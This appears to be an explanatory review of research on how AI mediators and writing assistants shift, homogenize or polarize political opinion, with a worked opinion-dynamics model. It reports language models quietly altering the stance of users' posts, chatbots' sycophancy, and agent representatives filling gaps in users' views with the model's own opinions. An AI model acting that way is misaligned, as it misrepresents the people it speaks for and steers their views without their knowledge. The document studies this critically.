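In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models from five families to improve social media posts on contested topics while keeping their voice and meaning. LinkedIn offered a similar feature for more than two years. The researchers scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), using software that compared its wording with posts already labelled for or against. They left out edits that reversed a post's position, since users would probably reject them.

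The models still shifted the opinions, mostly in similar directions, perhaps because they learned from much of the same internet text. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made posts more favourable on every topic in one set except atheism. That set included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the shift may reflect a general tendency to make posts sound positive rather than a political slant. The opinions the models stated correlated only moderately with how they edited (r = 0.41). They gave favourable opinions of atheism when asked directly, but tended to make people's posts less favourable to it. Someone who wants to know how a mediator will treat people's views therefore has to test it on their texts.

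No human readers scored the edits, so people might see smaller changes than the software did, or different ones.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also audited "Explain this post", a feature on X that uses the chatbot Grok to give readers context. They ran X's published instructions five times on each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion, which produced 1,170 short claims. Of the claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it. Most of the claims about pro-life posts were supportive, and 4% were opposed.

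The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. The imbalance depended on a guideline that told Grok to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Without it, neither the extra support for pro-life posts nor the extra opposition to pro-choice ones was statistically significant. When the models edited posts, they tended to favour abortion rights, whereas this guideline pushed Grok the other way. The audit shows that a company can change the direction of a bias with one sentence, but the posts dated from 2016 and covered one topic, so it doesn't show how the feature treats politics in general. Platforms that wrote different instructions could preserve some variety between their users, but each company would have a great deal of influence over its own users.

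Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that European Union law covers such biases. The rules on systemic risk deal with things like illegal or false content, and an edit that makes a post slightly more favourable is neither.

### Two camps that never hear each other

To work out what small edits might do over time, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of how opinions spread through a network. Everyone starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. At each step, people mix their initial opinion with what they think their neighbours believe, but they see the neighbours' opinions only after an AI has edited them:

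opinion as others see it = m × opinion + (1 − m) × ν

new opinion = λ × initial opinion + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' opinions as seen

The AI pulls each opinion toward its neutral point, ν, while keeping a share m of the original. The only opinion it leaves unchanged is ν itself. The weight λ measures how stubborn people are.

Suppose two equal camps start at 0.2 and 0.8 on votes at 16, and members listen only to their own side. They give their initial view a weight of 0.2. The AI keeps 0.8 of each opinion and pulls the rest toward 0.7. In the first step, it presents an opinion of 0.2 as 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30. The opponents hear one another sounding milder than they are and move to 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.28. In the next step, the AI starts from 0.28 and pulls again. Each camp eventually settles where another step would change nothing:

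final opinion = (0.2 × initial opinion + 0.112) / 0.36

The opponents end up at about 0.42 and the supporters at 0.76. The gap between them falls from 0.60 to 0.33 and the overall average rises from 0.50 to 0.59, although the two groups never exchanged arguments and nobody's opinion would have changed without the AI.

The table shows how the outcome depends on the neutral point. It gives the gaps before rounding.

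| AI's neutral point | Opponents settle at | Supporters settle at | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 for everyone | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 for everyone | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0 for opponents, 1 for supporters | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

An AI whose neutral point is exactly in the middle closes the gap just as much as one that leans toward lowering the age. Removing political slant from a mediator would keep the average where it was, but people would still become more alike. In the last row, the AI exaggerates what each camp already thinks and drives the camps apart. In this model, AI makes a society more uniform if it pulls everyone toward the same point, and more polarized if it pulls each side toward its own extreme.

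The group agreement index would not capture any of this. It stays at zero in every row because half the people are on each side of 0.5.

The network also makes the AI's bias larger. Editing everyone's initial opinion once, with the neutral point at 0.7, would raise the average by 0.04. The final rise is 0.089, about 2.2 times as much, because people pass on opinions that the AI has already shifted and the AI then shifts them again. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that when everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the multiplier is

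(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60% letting Gemma edit their posts, the long-run shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side, which is also when a referendum's result would be easiest to change.

These results come from a model, and nobody has measured the effect on a real platform. The model assumes that readers take the edited post as their friend's real opinion. If people came to expect AI to make everything sound more favourable, they might discount the favourable tone. The model also leaves out news and events, which could easily matter more than a small edit.

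### Writing that sounds alike

Experiments on AI-assisted writing test part of this chain by measuring how readers perceive people who use AI to express themselves. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 2,939 people to write paragraphs giving their political opinions. An AI model then wrote another version, which the writers could edit until it reflected their view. Another 11,091 people judged the writers from the paragraphs without knowing which paragraphs involved AI.

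In the main study, with 1,501 of the writers, AI made people seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. It also made them seem more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities that readers judged. Both can happen at once because supporters and opponents of a policy can sound further apart on the policy while all sounding equally sure, friendly and well educated. Writers converged in confidence mainly because AI made the least confident seem surer. It raised apparent confidence by 18.3 points for someone near the bottom of the range and by only 2.6 points for someone near the top.

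A person who struggles to write may welcome this. But if an unsure opponent of votes at 16 uses AI to write the paragraph that goes to a mediator, the other members and the mediator would no longer see that doubt, which is the best clue that this person might accept a compromise.

Writers edited the AI's version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time, even though most had said they didn't want AI to make their politics seem more extreme. Neither warning them about the distortion nor instructing the model to preserve their stance made a reliable difference. Training a reward model to choose less distorting drafts helped, but writers liked those drafts less, which is a problem for any mediator that learns from approval, as the Habermas Machine did. Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT distorted nearly every quality in the same direction, so switching between them wouldn't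 have restored much variety.

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. It also describes an experiment in which people individually came up with more ideas with ChatGPT, but the group's ideas became more alike because the model suggested similar things to different users. Users could see that their own lists had improved, but not that they overlapped with everyone else's.

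Using AI doesn't always make people's writing more alike. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found plenty of AI-generated text in the essays of students who had access to AI, but no sign that the essays had become more alike. When the students wrote without AI a week later, their work no longer showed traces of it. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that a single general assistant may lead many writers to similar ideas, whereas several assistants with different roles may expose them to a wider range.

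Similar wording can lead people to hold similar opinions, though it doesn't prove that they do. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports research in which AI writing suggestions nudged people's views even when they ignored the suggestions. A mediator that offered to finish people's sentences could therefore influence their opinions before it started combining them.

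### What happened on Reddit

The largest study of a real population points toward more division. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, analysed almost 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the same months a year earlier. They scored comments by how closely their phrases matched those used by Democrats or Republicans in Congress, so that "gun violence", for example, counted as Democratic and "gas prices" as Republican.

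After the release, comments by liberal authors became more liberal and comments by conservative authors more conservative, each by about 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1. Scores cluster so closely that a shift of this size would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Affective polarization did not increase, and comments became slightly less toxic and hostile, including those that a detector classed as human-written.

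Wang and colleagues think the cause is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whatever they are given. Replies that looked AI-assisted moved toward the position of the post they answered. This softened replies to opponents but hardened replies to allies, and the hardening was larger. This pattern resembles the last row of the table, where the AI gives each camp more of what it already believes.

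But the study's design could have produced some or all of the apparent polarization. The researchers labelled commenters as liberal or conservative from comments posted between June and the start of December 2021, a period that includes the first half of the comparison year. Someone labelled liberal because of a few unusually liberal comments that autumn would probably sound less liberal by January, even if nothing had happened. Both sides would then seem to drift toward the middle in the comparison year, and the ChatGPT year would look polarized next to it. The distortion should be greatest among people who rarely comment, because a few remarks decide their label, and the study found the largest effect in this group. Wang and colleagues tried several earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release and found no similar polarization. This makes the midterm elections an unlikely cause but doesn't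 clearly rule out the labelling problem.

The evidence on tone doesn't have this weakness, since the researchers didn't select authors for politeness. The evidence for sycophancy is less secure because it relies on the detector. The detector gave comments an average 28.6% chance of being human-written, although three of the four periods in the sample predate ChatGPT.

Wang and colleagues point out that the polarization, even if real, was in what people posted and not necessarily in what they believed. The finding also covers only ChatGPT's first three months, when its users may have been unusual.

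### A return to three television channels?

Several commentators expect AI to bring opinion closer together, as broadcasting once did. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, distinguishes "diverging" media, such as the printing press and social media, from "converging" media, such as American network television. In the mid-1960s, 90% of televisions in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three network newscasts. With so few competitors, the networks had little reason to differ, and they relied heavily on official sources. Matthews thinks chatbots may have a similar effect because a given model gives most people similar answers, and different models are trained on similar data.

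Matthews's main example concerns Renee Good, whom an American immigration agent shot and killed in her car in Minneapolis. People on X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok concluded from the video and eyewitness accounts that she had not, which annoyed many conservatives. According to Matthews, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave similar answers. People who started with different beliefs about the shooting could therefore have got the same account from competing companies' models.

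The historian Stephen Mihm calls the chatbot a "digital Walter Cronkite", after the CBS newsreader who ended his broadcasts with "And that's the way it is". But Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, also warns that broadcasting marginalised dissenters and that AI similarly favours conventional wisdom. Matthews illustrates the harm this can do with the journalist Howard K. Smith, whom CBS dismissed in 1961 for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the American South. A few years later, Smith could say the same things on air without trouble, but only because people outside the mainstream had kept arguing and changed mainstream opinion.

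The best-known numbers for the broadcast comparison come from Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, which used language models to play survey respondents. Every chatbot tested nudged these simulated respondents away from extreme positions, Grok toward the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek toward the centre-left. In UnHerd (2026), James Rosen-Birch points out that Burn-Murdoch calculated each respondent's new opinion as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's reply.

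This is the same arithmetic as in the two-camp example, where the AI keeps 0.8 of each opinion and pulls the rest toward its own. Under that formula, anyone more extreme than the chatbot's reply must become more moderate. The analysis is therefore useful evidence of where chatbots' answers lie, but not of how far real people would follow them. Burn-Murdoch says chatbots still moderated simulated hardliners on average when given the users' political leanings, which is some evidence that sycophancy doesn't cancel out the effect.

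Others doubt that the effect on society will be large in either direction. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that most people will go on consuming little political news, and that it will be difficult to change public opinion durably at scale with AI. Chatbots can be very persuasive in experiments, but people in those experiments have agreed to spend several minutes discussing politics. This reason for doubt applies less to AI mediators than to general chatbots, since everyone who uses a mediator is there to discuss an issue.

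### Representatives that deliberate for absent people

Mediators need people to take part, which limits how many groups they can reach. Habermolt removes that limit by giving each user an AI representative. The representative interviews the user, stores notes on their views, and can join new deliberations at regular intervals without asking the user. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks the proposed group statements.

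Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike than opinions that followed an interview on the topic. *Habermolt* reports average similarities of 0.745 and 0.649, where 1 means the same content. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents' opinions began with "Technical safety governance is ...", though nearly all the agents had substantial notes on their users. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar (0.747), and longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive.

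Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people willing to do one may have more distinctive views. The gap is still a reason to suspect that agents fill in missing information about a person with opinions the model would give anyway. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar when language models discussed issues with one another over several rounds. The models' final opinions depended very little on their initial ones. The formula by Tsirtsis and colleagues gives the same result as λ approaches zero. People who put no weight on their initial opinion would all end up at the AI's neutral point, so opponents and supporters of votes at 16 would both finish at 0.7.

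Users could restore some of the lost variety by correcting their agents, but few do. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of Habermolt's own agents, only eight had ever revised one, despite weekly emails that pointed out an action to review. The platform's records don't show whether those eight were fixing a mistake or had changed their minds. A council that received a consensus from 10,000 such agents might believe it reflected the views of 10,000 residents, even though it mostly reflected the opinion of one model.

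The residents might not have changed their minds. Their opinions would then be more alike only in the record, but the council would act on that record.

### Persuaded by the same reason

People's opinions can also become more alike because they have learned the same thing. According to The Living Library, Burn-Murdoch found that chatbots almost never agree with claims that vaccines cause autism or that elections were rigged. If millions of people gave up the belief about vaccines because a chatbot showed them the evidence, opinion would be less varied, but little of value would be lost, because they would have a good reason for their new view.

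The two-camp example is different because the opponents moved without hearing any reason to. They would have moved just as readily toward 0.3 if the AI's neutral point had been there. To tell these two kinds of change apart, an organiser could take groups discussing whether people should vote at 16, give them all the same evidence, and randomly assign each group a mediator that slightly favours either 16 or 18. If opponents change their minds because of the Austrian research on turnout, they should do so to a similar extent with both mediators. If each set of groups drifts toward its own mediator's position, the mediator is responsible for at least part of the change.

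Using two unaltered commercial models would be a weaker test, because both may lean the same way. Groups would then pass the test by agreeing with one another, even though the models' shared lean had produced the agreement. The organiser would need comparison groups with human mediators or no mediator. DeepMind's virtual assembly had no such groups, so its results can't show whether the shared shifts on prisons and asylum came from good arguments or from the model.

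Asking people for their reasons helps too. Someone who has learned about the Austrian research can explain why it matters and what would change their mind again. But people can repeat a reason the mediator supplied, and if thousands give it in almost the same words, an organiser can't be sure how many have thought about it. A follow-up question the mediator never discussed, such as whether the same evidence supports votes at 14, would be harder to answer by repetition.
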